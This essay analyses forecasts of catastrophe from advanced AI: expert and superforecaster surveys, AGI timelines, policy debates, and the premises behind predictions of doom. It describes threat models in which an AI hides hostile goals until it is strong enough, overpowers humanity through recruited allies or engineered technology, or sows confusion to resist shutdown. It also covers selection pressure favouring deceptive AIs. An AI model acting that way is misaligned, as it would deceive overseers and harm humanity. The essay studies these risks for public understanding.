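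On this evidence, much of the dispute is about timing. If the sceptics' 30% came from a constant hazard, the risk by 2100 would be almost 3%. They must therefore expect most of the danger to come later, or expect most of the bad outcomes to fall short of an existential catastrophe. However, nobody has tested a thousand-year forecast, and the two sides may have reached similar totals with quite different ideas of what would go wrong.

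In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the concerned group relied on long theoretical arguments. One commenter on the study suggested this was because anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain it in several steps, while a sceptic can just point out that it has never happened. Another thought this was probably right, but replied that if a long argument about the future fails to persuade people with good forecasting records, it is probably not strong enough. Both points are fair. Good forecasters' doubts are evidence against an argument, but these forecasters earned their records mostly on questions where little changed within a year, and the most surprising answers in the 2022 tournament were to questions about AI.

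### Estimates from 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In May and June 2026 it asked them about AI-related catastrophes that kill more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports their answers for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

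In September the Forecasting Research Institute also began publishing estimates from AI models. It asks four leading models the same kind of question and takes the median of their answers (*Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts*, 2026).

| Chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing over a tenth of humanity | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
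| AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Expert panel, 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Expert panel, if progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Expert panel, if progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Four AI models, September 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The 2026 panel gave lower figures than the experts did in 2022, but the two groups were made up of different people, so the difference doesn't show that experts have become less worried. Comparing the two scenarios is more informative because the same experts answered for both. They think a catastrophe by 2100 is five times as likely if progress is rapid. Their overall estimates therefore depend heavily on how fast they expect progress to be, and experts have a poor record of forecasting timing.

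The institute argues for using AI models because one of them equalled superforecasters on its forecasting benchmark in July 2026. The models can also update hundreds of estimates whenever the news changes, which would tire human forecasters. But the benchmark tests short-range forecasting, so the models' accuracy on catastrophes in 2100 is as untested as that of human superforecasters. The models were also trained on human writing that includes many published estimates of this risk, so their agreement with the 2022 experts is weak independent support. Their estimates for 2050 also vary, from 1.5% to 7.5%.

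Forecasts of smaller disasters will be easier to check. In the same 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster gave 70%. Both groups thought that if such an event happens, there is a one-in-four chance it will come by 2031. An event much sooner or later than that would show whether these forecasters tend to underestimate or overestimate harm from AI, but it would be weaker evidence about whether a small disaster can grow into one that kills hundreds of millions.

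### How the expected date of advanced AI has moved

Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive have changed quickly. As the opening section described, the pooled forecast on Metaculus moved from 2049 to 2033 in two years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that between the 2022 and 2023 rounds of a large survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task moved from 2060 to 2047.

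The 2023 survey also asked when machines would have taken over all human work. The median answer was 2116, which was 48 years earlier than in the previous survey but 69 years after the date given for machines becoming better than people at everything. Employers need time to adopt a technology, but a delay that long is hard to believe. Sarma and colleagues add that rewording a question can move the answer by ten to fifteen years. Many of the researchers probably had no settled view, so the wording influenced their answers.

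The panel's spring 2026 estimates, reported in Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), are more cautious than much of the public discussion. The median expert gives an 80% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2100, where AGI means an affordable system that can outdo nine in ten professionals at nearly all their desk work. If AGI arrives by then, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance of 2039 or earlier. In 2022 the superforecasters expected slower progress than the experts did, but their median year is now slightly earlier, at 2047.

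The same survey asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete in 80% of attempts by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert needs. The experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. When the survey opened on 20 April, the best result was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the research organisation METR published a result of 3.1 hours, which meant that AI had made most of the year's expected progress in under three weeks.

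In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, moved its forecast dates much earlier. Everyone who wrote the update thinks that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow its development. Before the update, none of them thought it more likely than not to arrive before 2029. The group had moved its dates later during 2025.

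Sarma and colleagues think the general move towards earlier dates is more convincing because it appears in surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power. These methods are not fully independent, however, because forecasters read one another's work and react to the same new AI systems. A forecaster who has taken all the evidence into account should be as likely to move to a later date as to an earlier one, because any predictable revision should already be in the forecast. Repeated moves towards earlier dates therefore suggest that many forecasters were slow to react to the evidence, although a few real surprises, such as ChatGPT in 2022, could produce the same pattern.

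### Should governments use these probabilities?

In a 2024 essay, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. They considered three ways to estimate the risk. A forecaster can count similar past events, as insurers do, but no past event is similar enough to extinction by AI. A forecaster can also calculate the risk from a well-tested theory, as astronomers do for asteroid impacts, but there is no such theory of AI. The third way is personal judgment, and Narayanan and Kapoor saw no reason for a government to restrict people's freedom because of an estimate that other reasonable people could reject.

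Narayanan and Kapoor argued that a good forecasting record doesn't show that someone can accurately estimate the chance of very rare events, because even a hundredfold error in those estimates barely affects a forecaster's score. They recommended policies that make sense across a wide range of risk estimates, such as helping society withstand attacks and accidents.

The economist and journalist Tim Harford is also doubtful. In *The problem with P(doom)* (2026), he observes that people make predictions for many reasons besides accuracy, such as attracting attention or improving their reputations. He adds that even an accurate number may not help. A maker of mainframe computers once carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power, but gave no serious thought to what kind of machine would supply it. Even with a perfect forecast of demand, the company would not have known that customers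 would buy laptops and game consoles instead of mainframes. In the same way, a government told that the chance of extinction is 10% would not know which danger to guard against.

In his 2026 essay on computer forecasts of doom, the computer scientist Ben Recht calls scenarios such as *AI 2027* "design documents, not forecasts". He argues that they collect the plans of engineers and executives, whose companies then spend trillions of dollars carrying them out, so it is not impressive when the predictions come true. He also objects that putting a political choice into technical language shuts out people whose lives the choice will affect.

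If Recht is right, the forecasts may still be accurate about when companies will build advanced AI, since a well-funded plan is good evidence of what will happen next. But we could infer little from that success about whether the result will be a catastrophe, because judging that takes technical knowledge of the AI itself.

Supporters of these estimates have several replies. The blogger Scott Alexander argued earlier in 2024 that probabilities for one-off events are useful because they are clearer than words like "unlikely", which may mean 30% to one person and 1% to another. Tetlock and colleagues add that anyone who gives no weight at all to people with good forecasting records must be certain that the past is no longer a guide to the future. In their earlier paper on judgments of existential risk, Karger and colleagues argue that even small improvements in forecasts one to five years ahead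 could save a very large number of lives in expectation.

As a compromise, Sarma and colleagues propose using forecasts to choose which scenarios to prepare for. Military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. Governments could likewise plan for the early arrival of advanced AI and decide in advance what evidence would put those plans into effect. But no government can prepare for everything, so planners still need at least a rough idea of which scenarios are more likely.

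How much this dispute matters depends on what a policy costs. Suppose a safety measure would reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe by a tenth, and that such a catastrophe would kill 800 million people. The measure would save 1.7 million lives on average if the superforecasters' 2022 estimate of 2.13% is right, and 9.6 million if the AI experts' 12% is right. At $100 billion, it would cost about $59,000 per life saved under the first estimate and $10,000 under the second. American regulators routinely approve rules that cost millions of dollars for each life saved, so both groups should support the measure.

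If the measure were a long worldwide halt to AI development that cost $50 trillion in lost growth, it would cost about $29 million per life by the superforecasters' estimate and about $5 million by the experts'. American agencies value a life at roughly $13 million, so the decision would depend on which of two untested estimates was used. The example also assumes that we know how much the measure would reduce the risk. None of the surveys covered that, and it may be even harder to forecast than the risk itself.

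## The argument that superintelligence would end in catastrophe

In *Hard Calls and Easy Calls*, the introduction to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares count the date of the first superintelligence as a hard call and decline to predict it. But they think it is an easy call that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds one with anything like present methods.

### The Wright brothers and Szilard

People have misjudged when new technologies would arrive, even when they were about to build them. According to the companion website to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Wilbur Wright predicted, when he was discouraged, that powered flight was a thousand years away. Two years later, the *New York Times* estimated that it would take one to ten million years. The Wright brothers flew about two months later.

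In *Why write a book about superhuman AI as an extinction threat?*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that Leo Szilard had his insight about nuclear chain reactions in 1933. He patented the idea and assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret, but he could not foresee the path to a bomb. He suspected that beryllium, and later indium, could sustain a chain reaction, and he was wrong about both. On 21 December 1938, after disappointing experiments, he wrote to the Admiralty suggesting that it withdraw the patent. Hahn and Strassmann had found the first evidence of uranium fission only days earlier, and in January Szilard hurriedly retracted the letter.

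Szilard's case supports confident forecasts of a technology better than forecasts of catastrophe. Atomic bombs destroyed two cities, but anyone who predicted from Szilard's idea of a chain reaction that they would soon destroy civilisation would have been wrong. Physicists could calculate how much energy a chain reaction would release, but they couldn't predict from this how governments would use the bombs.

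### Five premises

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that Yudkowsky and Soares never lay out their premises cleanly. The three critics run Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs with AI, so they have a stake in the matter, but the complaint is reasonable. The case comes down to five claims:

1. Somebody builds a superintelligence with methods like today's.
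2. Its goals are not the ones its developers intended.
3. It is able to overpower humanity.
4. Its goals leave no room for people.
5. People get no second try.

The book's title assumes the first claim, but anyone who wants the overall chance of catastrophe has to estimate the probability of all five.

### Somebody builds it

Confidence that somebody will build a superintelligence rests on there being many chances to build one, which add up over time, and many ways to do it. Several companies in more than one country are trying, so if one fails the others can carry on. No known law of nature rules it out. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, points out that a human brain has to fit inside a skull and run on about 20 watts. Its neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a computer's clock ticks about ten million times faster. Speed alone doesn't produce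 intelligence, but there is little reason to think that the human brain is as intelligent as a machine can be.

However, all these routes depend on advanced chips, large amounts of electricity and the permission of governments. A treaty that cut off the chips would block most of the routes at once, and Yudkowsky and Soares wrote their book to bring about such a treaty. The technical conditions for this forecast are largely met, but it also assumes that governments will not stop the work for good.

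### Unintended goals

The same reasoning doesn't show that a superintelligence would have harmful goals. Companies are competing to build a superintelligence, but none wants one that kills its owners, and many researchers are working to prevent that. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore need a separate reason to expect those efforts to fail.

Yudkowsky and Soares start from how developers make modern AI. A training program adjusts billions of numbers until the system's answers score well, and nobody writes the system's goals into those numbers. Many goals could produce the same good behaviour during training, and only a few of them are what the developers intended. They conclude that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own".

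In *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc*, Yudkowsky (2008) calls forecasts like this "antipredictions". In one of his examples, a reporter asks a man about his odds of winning the lottery. "Fifty-fifty," the man says, "either I win or I don't." The forecast that he will lose just treats his ticket like the millions of others, though it may sound bold to him. Yudkowsky similarly predicts that aliens would have no sense of humour, because minds with one occupy only a small region of the space of possible minds.

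An antiprediction is sound only if nothing favours the unlikely-looking result. This holds for a lottery ticket because the draw is random, but developers choose an AI's training to favour the goals they want. We can therefore conclude little from counting possible goals until someone shows how strongly training selects among them. Thorstad's objection about counting ways to count sheep raises the same problem for theorems about power-seeking.

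Yudkowsky and Soares compare training with evolution to show that training selects weakly. Evolution selected people for having descendants and produced people who enjoy ice cream. Barnett and colleagues reply that evolution could change only the genome, which contains nothing that a person learns during life. The human genome holds about six billion bits, while the brain has at least a hundred trillion connections. Training adjusts an AI's connections directly, so they think it is more like bringing up a child. They argue that someone raised where everyone thinks it immoral to lend money at interest will reliably think so too.

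The moneylending example is less reassuring than those who cite it suggest. The medieval Church condemned interest, but Europe's bankers charged it under other names. Directly adjusting an AI gives developers a lot of control over how it behaves in the situations they train it on. But an AI that shares its developers' goals and one that aims only for high marks may behave identically in those situations and differently later, when they have other options.

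Theory has not settled this dispute. One reader of a long exchange between Carlsmith and Soares remarked that confidence either way seems unjustified about systems that nobody yet knows how to build. The behaviour of current models is relevant evidence, but the two sides interpret it in opposite ways. This premise would be easy to judge if someone had shown that training nearly always misses the intended goals, but nobody has yet done so.

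### Overpowering humanity

The claim that a superintelligence could overpower humanity relies on a comparison with a chess engine, but nobody has measured how much more skilled it would have to be to overcome people's material advantage.

Writers on AI often use a comparison between humans and chimpanzees as a substitute for such a measurement. Humans decide what happens to chimpanzees, mostly because humans are more intelligent. Carlsmith thinks this comparison is suggestive but "far from airtight", since chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice. Greater intelligence brings control only when it produces something like human technology and organisation.

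In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares says he thinks an AI could use its lead to earn money online, hire people to do laboratory work without meeting them, and design microscopic machines that spread unnoticed into everyone's blood and then kill everyone at once. He thinks the only real obstacle to building such machines is working out how to do it. Carlsmith replies that a takeover story is harder to make convincing without such machines, engineered diseases or unlimited skill at hacking. A story about nanotechnology is a forecast of the path to catastrophe, so doubts about it don't refute the predicted outcome. But if most of the imagined paths require the same few technologies, they are not independent, and one physical obstacle could block several of them.

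An AI might not have to face the world's armies alone. In a November 2026 lecture, Paul Christiano, who led work at OpenAI on making AI pursue intended goals, argued that an AI could recruit human allies and play people with conflicting aims against each other (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). Hernán Cortés set a human precedent in 1521, when he conquered the Aztec capital with about a thousand Spaniards and tens of thousands of local allies, aided by a smallpox epidemic.

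On balance, this premise is more secure than the one about goals if the AI is far enough ahead. It is much less secure for the first AI that is somewhat better than people, which would also face other AIs about as capable as itself.

### No room for people

An AI pursuing goals that nobody intended could kill people as a side effect, for example by taking the land, energy and materials they need to live. This premise relies on very different goals leading to the same outcome, because they would give an AI similar reasons to gather resources and remove threats.

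A common objection is that an AI that cared about people even slightly could leave them the Earth, which intercepts less than one part in two billion of the Sun's light, and use the rest of the solar system. In a 2024 essay, Yudkowsky answered that the billionaire Bernard Arnault, with $170 billion, would not give a stranger $77, which is about the same fraction. The comparison shows that someone may refuse to give something up even when it is a tiny share of what they have. However, many rich people give away much more than that fraction because they care a little about strangers. Whether an AI would do the same depends on the goals it gets from training, so we can't be more certain of this premise than we are of those goals.

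Carlsmith makes the weaker claim that if AIs permanently took power from nearly everyone against their will, there is a 95% chance this would be an existential catastrophe, though people might still be alive. He is skeptical of the hope that all intelligent beings will come to share the right values, because if programmers design an AI to lose at chess, making it more intelligent won't make it play to win.

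### No second try

Extinction is irreversible, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI takeover to be irreversible too. They divide the future at the moment when an AI becomes able to take over. Before that moment, it is too weak to kill everyone or to stop engineers from changing its goals. Afterwards, it would succeed if it tried. Engineers can test their methods only before that moment, but the methods have to work after it.

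Both sides agree that people couldn't recover from extinction, but they disagree about how much people can learn beforehand. Barnett and colleagues expect them to learn a great deal. Engineers made cars and planes safer by building them, watching them fail and fixing the faults. Language models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5, and Barnett and colleagues credit OpenAI's releasing each version and correcting the problems users encountered.

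They also doubt that there will be a single moment when AI becomes dangerous. Microsoft, for example, is hard to switch off but far too weak to take over the world. AIs will probably pass through a similar stage, when they can resist control only in some circumstances, and people will have time to notice problems. If parents used genetic engineering to make each generation more intelligent, their descendants might eventually be able to defeat everyone else, but it would be odd to say that people had only one try at making this safe.

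Yudkowsky and Soares answer by comparing AIs to dragons raised as slaves. Slow growth helps the owner little, because once the dragons mature "they will all look at each other and nod and then roast you." Barnett and colleagues reply that since dragons don't exist, nobody knows whether slow growth would help. Carlsmith provides a better argument for the same conclusion. An AI with long-term goals that conflict with ours has a reason to behave well until it is strong enough to win, which may be long after its release. Engineers would fix the failures they could see and mistake the absence of other visible failures for success.

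In 2022 Christiano accepted that methods for controlling a dangerously capable AI must work the first time it could take over. He rejected a claim often confused with this one, that people can't learn anything useful from earlier, weaker AIs. Yudkowsky and Soares's forecast depends on the first claim and also on the lessons from weaker AIs failing when an AI could first take over. The fact that extinction is permanent doesn't make that failure likely.

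The likelihood of catastrophe depends on whether every safeguard must work or only one. Suppose safety requires twenty independent fixes, each with a 95% chance of still working once the AI is much more capable. The chance that all of them hold is 36%. Now suppose there are three safeguards, any one of which would prevent a takeover, and each has a 20% chance of failing. If they fail independently, the chance that all three fail is under 1%. The true chance would be higher, since an AI trying to escape would look for weaknesses that the safeguards share.

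Gradual progress might also help, because if AIs about as capable as human researchers exist for a few years before much stronger ones, people can put them to work on the problem. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, a late-2025 essay, Carlsmith writes that the best available plan is to hope for luck or have AIs find the solution. He considers this nowhere near good enough, partly because researchers would have to make rapid progress in a field where they can't learn by trial and error from the most dangerous failures. He accepts a version of the no-second-try premise, but doesn't think it makes catastrophe nearly certain.

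The remaining objection is that people will react to smaller disasters. In his exchange with Soares, Carlsmith imagines an AI that crashes the financial system and kills 50 million people with a biological weapon before governments shut down the internet to stop it. He expects research bans to follow, along with threats of war against anyone who built a similar system. Soares agrees that such an event might be enough but thinks it unlikely, because few AIs would be able to kill 50 million people without being able to kill everyone.

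History partly supports both of them. Covid-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion by one estimate, and governments have since done less to prevent the next pandemic than that figure would justify. But in 1987, two years after scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, governments agreed to phase out the main chemicals that destroy ozone. An AI could also interfere with the response in ways that a virus or a gas can't. Gibbs quotes Christiano's warning that if a government tried to shut an AI down, the AI could "create confusion about what is happening", so that the public might not know whether to blame the AI, the government or a technology company.

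Soares also told Carlsmith that he would give humanity much better odds if AI of this kind arrived after 2070. So even in his view the outcome depends partly on the date, presumably because later arrival would leave more time for research. The easy call therefore includes a rough timing forecast that someone will build superintelligence before people understand how to control it.

### Slow loss of control and selection

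Other writers reach a similar conclusion without supposing that an AI plans to take over. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over these roles, voters and workers lose much of their bargaining power, even if each AI does exactly what its owner wants. A government funded by oil can already ignore its citizens more easily than one that relies on their taxes.

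This argument relies on steady pressure from competition, since a company or country that keeps people in charge may fall behind one that doesn't. It doesn't require a superintelligence with unintended goals or a single moment of defeat. The slow pace gives people more time to respond, but Kulveit and colleagues worry that people will lose the means to respond as the need grows. The forecast is wrong if people secure their influence early, for example through laws that give them ownership of AI companies or a final say over what AI does, and those laws survive the competition.

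Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety applies Darwin's reasoning to AIs in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Evolution by natural selection requires only variation, some continuity from one generation to the next, and differences in how well the variants spread. Hendrycks expects AIs to meet all three conditions, and he expects competition between companies and between armies to favour AIs that deceive people and seek power.

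Selection can make an outcome predictable even if its date is uncertain. Suppose 1% of AI systems are willing to break rules for their owners' benefit, and their numbers grow by 10% a year relative to the others. They will be the majority after about 48 years. If they start at 0.1%, they will still become the majority, but after about 72 years. This result depends on the advantage lasting. If regulators fined the owners heavily enough to turn the 10% advantage into a disadvantage, rule-breaking systems would die out, whatever their starting share. Selection can also favour obedience when people do the selecting, as when they bred wolves into dogs. Hendrycks's forecast holds only if competition leaves people little choice about which AI systems to use.

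These arguments make the overall conclusion depend less on any one premise. If a superintelligence turned out to have harmless goals, people could still lose control gradually. But the arguments also weaken the claim that everyone would die, since in many of these futures people survive with little influence.

### Carlsmith's six steps

Carlsmith wrote his 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded much of the early research on AI safety. He considered AIs that make and carry out plans, understand how gaining power would help those plans, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power. He estimated the chance of each step towards a catastrophe by 2070, assuming the earlier steps had happened. Soares later gave his own quick estimates for the same steps.

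| Step, given the ones above it | Carlsmith, 2021 | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such AIs | 65% | 85% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 100% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 90% |
| Some seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 95% |
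| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% |
| All six | 5% | 69% |

Carlsmith called his numbers unstable. When he tried low and high values for each step, the total ranged from about 1% to 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He also slightly distrusted the whole picture because it felt like "a very specific way things could go", and because most of the people he discussed it with were already worried. In May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10%. In the essay on his move to Anthropic, he put the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in "double digits", this time without a deadline.

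Unlike Yudkowsky and Soares, Carlsmith shows where a reader can disagree. Someone who thinks advanced AI is certain by 2070 can replace his 65% with 100%, which raises his overall estimate only from 5% to 8%. Most of the difference between his estimate and Soares's comes from two steps, how hard it is to make AI safe and whether people can contain the damage. Using Soares's figures for just those two steps raises Carlsmith's estimate to 27%.

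### Multiplying premises and adding routes

The estimated probability of catastrophe can depend greatly on whether an argument requires every premise to be true or only one of several routes to occur. If six independent premises each have an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is 0.8⁶, or 26%. If five independent routes to disaster each have a 10% chance, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, which is higher even though each route is unlikely.

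Yudkowsky thinks splitting a claim into stages usually makes the estimated probability too low. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* gives his main example. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to become the Republican presidential candidate. Silver gave Trump at most a 50% chance at each stage, and so about 2% overall. By late March 2016 Trump had passed the first four. Silver's figures then implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets gave 75%.

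A low forecast in 2015 may still have been reasonable. According to Arbital, the mistake was to keep the later stages at 50% without allowing for what success in the earlier ones would reveal. A candidate who has won four difficult stages is probably stronger than first thought. People also tend to choose probabilities near the middle, so a sceptic can make almost anything look unlikely by listing more stages. Some stages may also turn out to be unnecessary, as when Trump won enough delegates to avoid a fight at the party convention.

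The effect of a shared cause can be large. Suppose some underlying theory has a 62.5% chance of being right. If it is right, each of six premises is 98% likely, and if it is wrong, each is 50% likely. Each premise considered alone is still 80% likely, but the chance that all six are true is 56%, more than twice the 26% for independent premises.

Soares suspects that something like this happened in Carlsmith's report. If someone tries to sound reasonably uncertain about each of n stages, their overall estimate tends towards 1 in 2ⁿ, or about 1.6% for six stages and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between these, and he got about the same figure from a version with three stages. Soares suggests also writing the case for survival as a list of things that must all go right. In his example, survival requires at least twenty years to prepare (50%), a fairly easy alignment problem (75%) and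 careful researchers (60%), for an overall chance of 22.5%.

Carlsmith replies that people might survive without all three. He also thinks arguments differ in how many separate steps they contain. If someone predicts that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you, it makes sense to multiply the probabilities of the steps. Doing this well means splitting an argument where its parts are separate and making any shared cause its own premise. He sees no strong reason for the difficulty of making AI safe to be linked to when AI arrives or how well governments respond.

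Yudkowsky goes further and advises against multiplying stages at all. He criticised, among other examples, the programmer Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them, will work. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman agrees that people can misuse the method. But for cryonics to work, it does seem that the freezing has to preserve the brain, the organisation storing it has to survive, and somebody has to invent a way to revive it. Refusing to multiply in such a case would hide real reasons for doubt.

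Listing routes can also create the opposite error, an overestimate. If five routes each have a 3% chance but a forecaster gives each a cautious-sounding 10%, the estimated total rises from 14% to 41%. With ten routes at 10%, it reaches 65%. The mistake is harder to catch when the forecaster says only that there are many ways for things to go wrong, without giving numbers.

A shared cause also makes it more likely that all the premises in a list are true together, but less likely that at least one of several routes to catastrophe succeeds. Suppose there is a 50% chance that all five routes are closed, perhaps because AIs turn out to have harmless goals, and that otherwise each has an independent 20% chance of succeeding. Each route then has a 10% chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds is 34%, compared with 41% if the five 10% chances were independent.

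Yudkowsky's 2008 essay favours arguments that list several routes to an outcome, because "this or that" is more probable than "this and that". One reader complained that he kept arguing that a sudden leap in AI ability was possible and then treating it as inevitable. The complaint also applies to the case for catastrophe. Listing many routes to a takeover can help to show that a hostile superintelligence would succeed, but not that a superintelligence would be hostile. Hostility is still a separate premise, and its probability must be multiplied with the others.

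Neither charge explains much of the disagreement between Soares and Carlsmith. Soares got 69% from the same six stages and 77% from three, so using three stages instead of six raised his estimate by only eight percentage points. The difference between his and Carlsmith's views about controlling AI had a much larger effect.

### Where leading figures stood in late 2026

These probabilities became a public issue in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had earlier worked at OpenAI, resigned in a widely shared post. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that people were alarmed to learn that AI researchers routinely put the risk of catastrophe at 10%, 20% or more. A companion article, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), notes that there is no scientific way to determine the odds. It quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying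 "we are just sailing in unknown waters".

The same week, Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC that 10% was "a not unreasonable estimate" of the chance that humanity dies out. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reports this along with Christiano's warning of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Christiano had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and people to make it safe, so his warning was more surprising than one from Yudkowsky would have been. In 2023, he had put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, with no deadline.

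Christiano, by then a member of the OpenAI Foundation's board, gave more detail in November at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, which Field describes as a "three-year alarm bell" about AI outsmarting human control (2026, *'Sock puppets'*). He puts the risk of an AI takeover in the coming year at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He also told Patel that, if nobody slows down, there is a one-in-three chance that a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year (2026, *Paul Christiano*). If a takeover would require such a system, the two figures imply that, if one were built, there would be about a 30% chance of a takeover within the year.

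Christiano also thinks that no single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control a superintelligence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarises Christiano's overall view as a 50% chance of disaster if the companies press ahead as fast as they can. Christiano therefore accepts much of the case that building superintelligence with present methods is extremely dangerous, but he doesn't think the outcome is easy to predict. Unlike Yudkowsky and Soares, he is also willing to give dates.

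Prominent people who issue warnings are not a fair sample of expert opinion. In the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 5% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. Barnett and his co-authors expect AI to cause problems like those of existing systems, such as flattering users and cheating on tasks.

People who disagree widely about the odds of catastrophe can still support similar policies. Yudkowsky and Soares want a worldwide halt. Christiano wants AI companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research from theft, because otherwise China could steal a superintelligence and the companies could no longer slow down safely. Carlsmith wants governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence until researchers understand far better how to control it, though he went to work at Anthropic.

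Christiano's forecast for the coming year can be checked soon, but a year without a takeover would be only weak evidence against it. Someone who initially found his 10% and a sceptic's 0.1% equally credible should then lower the probability that Christiano's figure is right from 50% to 47%.

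## What should be visible before the catastrophe

A quiet year is very weak evidence because Christiano and the sceptics both expect one. To find out which of two theories is right, people need an interim prediction on which the theories differ. Critics complain that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory makes almost no such predictions.

### Are endpoints easier to predict?

In 2024 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, announced that it would try to persuade governments to shut down the development of the most advanced AI. It did not plan to build demonstrations of frightening abilities, because the ones that worried it most could not yet be demonstrated, and "by the time they can, it will be too late", it explained.

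Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded Mechanize, objected in a comment on MIRI's post that MIRI's researchers rarely make new predictions about what will happen before the catastrophe, which makes their theory look unfalsifiable. He argued that if they understand AI well enough to be more than 80% sure of doom, they should be able to predict something sooner. Yudkowsky's usual answer is that endpoints can be easier to predict than intermediate points. Barnett called this a "cop-out", because forecasts are normally less accurate the further ahead they are.

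A commenter, quetzal_rainbow, replied that such forecasts are ordinary. Climate scientists can say something about the climate in 2100 without knowing the weather two months from now. A radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute has an even chance of surviving the first minute, but its chance of surviving an hour is about one in a billion billion.

Barnett answered that the climate comparison compares predicting an average with predicting a single value. For it to support Yudkowsky, the climate of 2100 would have to be easier to predict than the climate of 2040, and it isn't. He accepted that some end states are easier to predict than what comes before them, such as the equilibrium of a chemical reaction, but chemists have strong evidence that reactions reach equilibrium. He had seen no comparable argument that the world would end up in one particular state however people built advanced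 AI, or that nobody would be alive in that state.

The blogger 1a3orn took a position between these two, arguing that a true theory of how a process ends usually implies something about the middle, though not everything that happens on the way. A climate forecast for 2100 implies something about 2040 and 2070. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can predict where telescopes should see it beforehand, but not what colour it will be.

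The example of the radioactive atom supports this middle position. Nobody can say when a single atom will decay, but the theory that gives it a 50% chance of decaying within a minute also implies that about half of a million such atoms will decay in that time. Physicists trust the forecast for the single atom because they have checked similar forecasts for large numbers of atoms.

Another commenter offered Leonardo da Vinci as an exception, since he could tell from watching birds that flight was possible without foreseeing any stage in the development of aircraft. Barnett disputed only the claim that doom is more than 80% likely, not that superintelligence is possible or even that it could be dangerous. That distinction is fair, because Leonardo could infer from birds that flying machines could exist, but not how many would crash.

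Yudkowsky's theory does have some implications for the period before the catastrophe. In a 2021 debate about how suddenly AI would transform the economy, he and Christiano discussed whether world output would double over four years before it first doubled within one. Doubling over four years requires growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% now. Yudkowsky replied that he mainly expected growth to stay at 5% a year until "everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds". Several years of 19% growth would therefore count against his version of the theory. Ordinary growth wouldn't support it, though, because people who expect no catastrophe also expect ordinary growth.

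### How much a calm period should count

Suppose someone thinks a theory of catastrophe and a more hopeful rival are equally likely to be right. The theory implies a 95% chance that the next few years will be calm, and the rival implies 99%. If the years are calm, Bayes' rule puts belief in the theory at

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.99) = 49%

If the theory had implied only a 40% chance of calm, the same years would reduce belief to 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.99), or 29%. A forecaster who expected trouble soon should lose a good deal of credibility, while one who expected calm until the end should lose almost none. But small losses add up, and after ten calm periods like the first, belief would be down to 40%.

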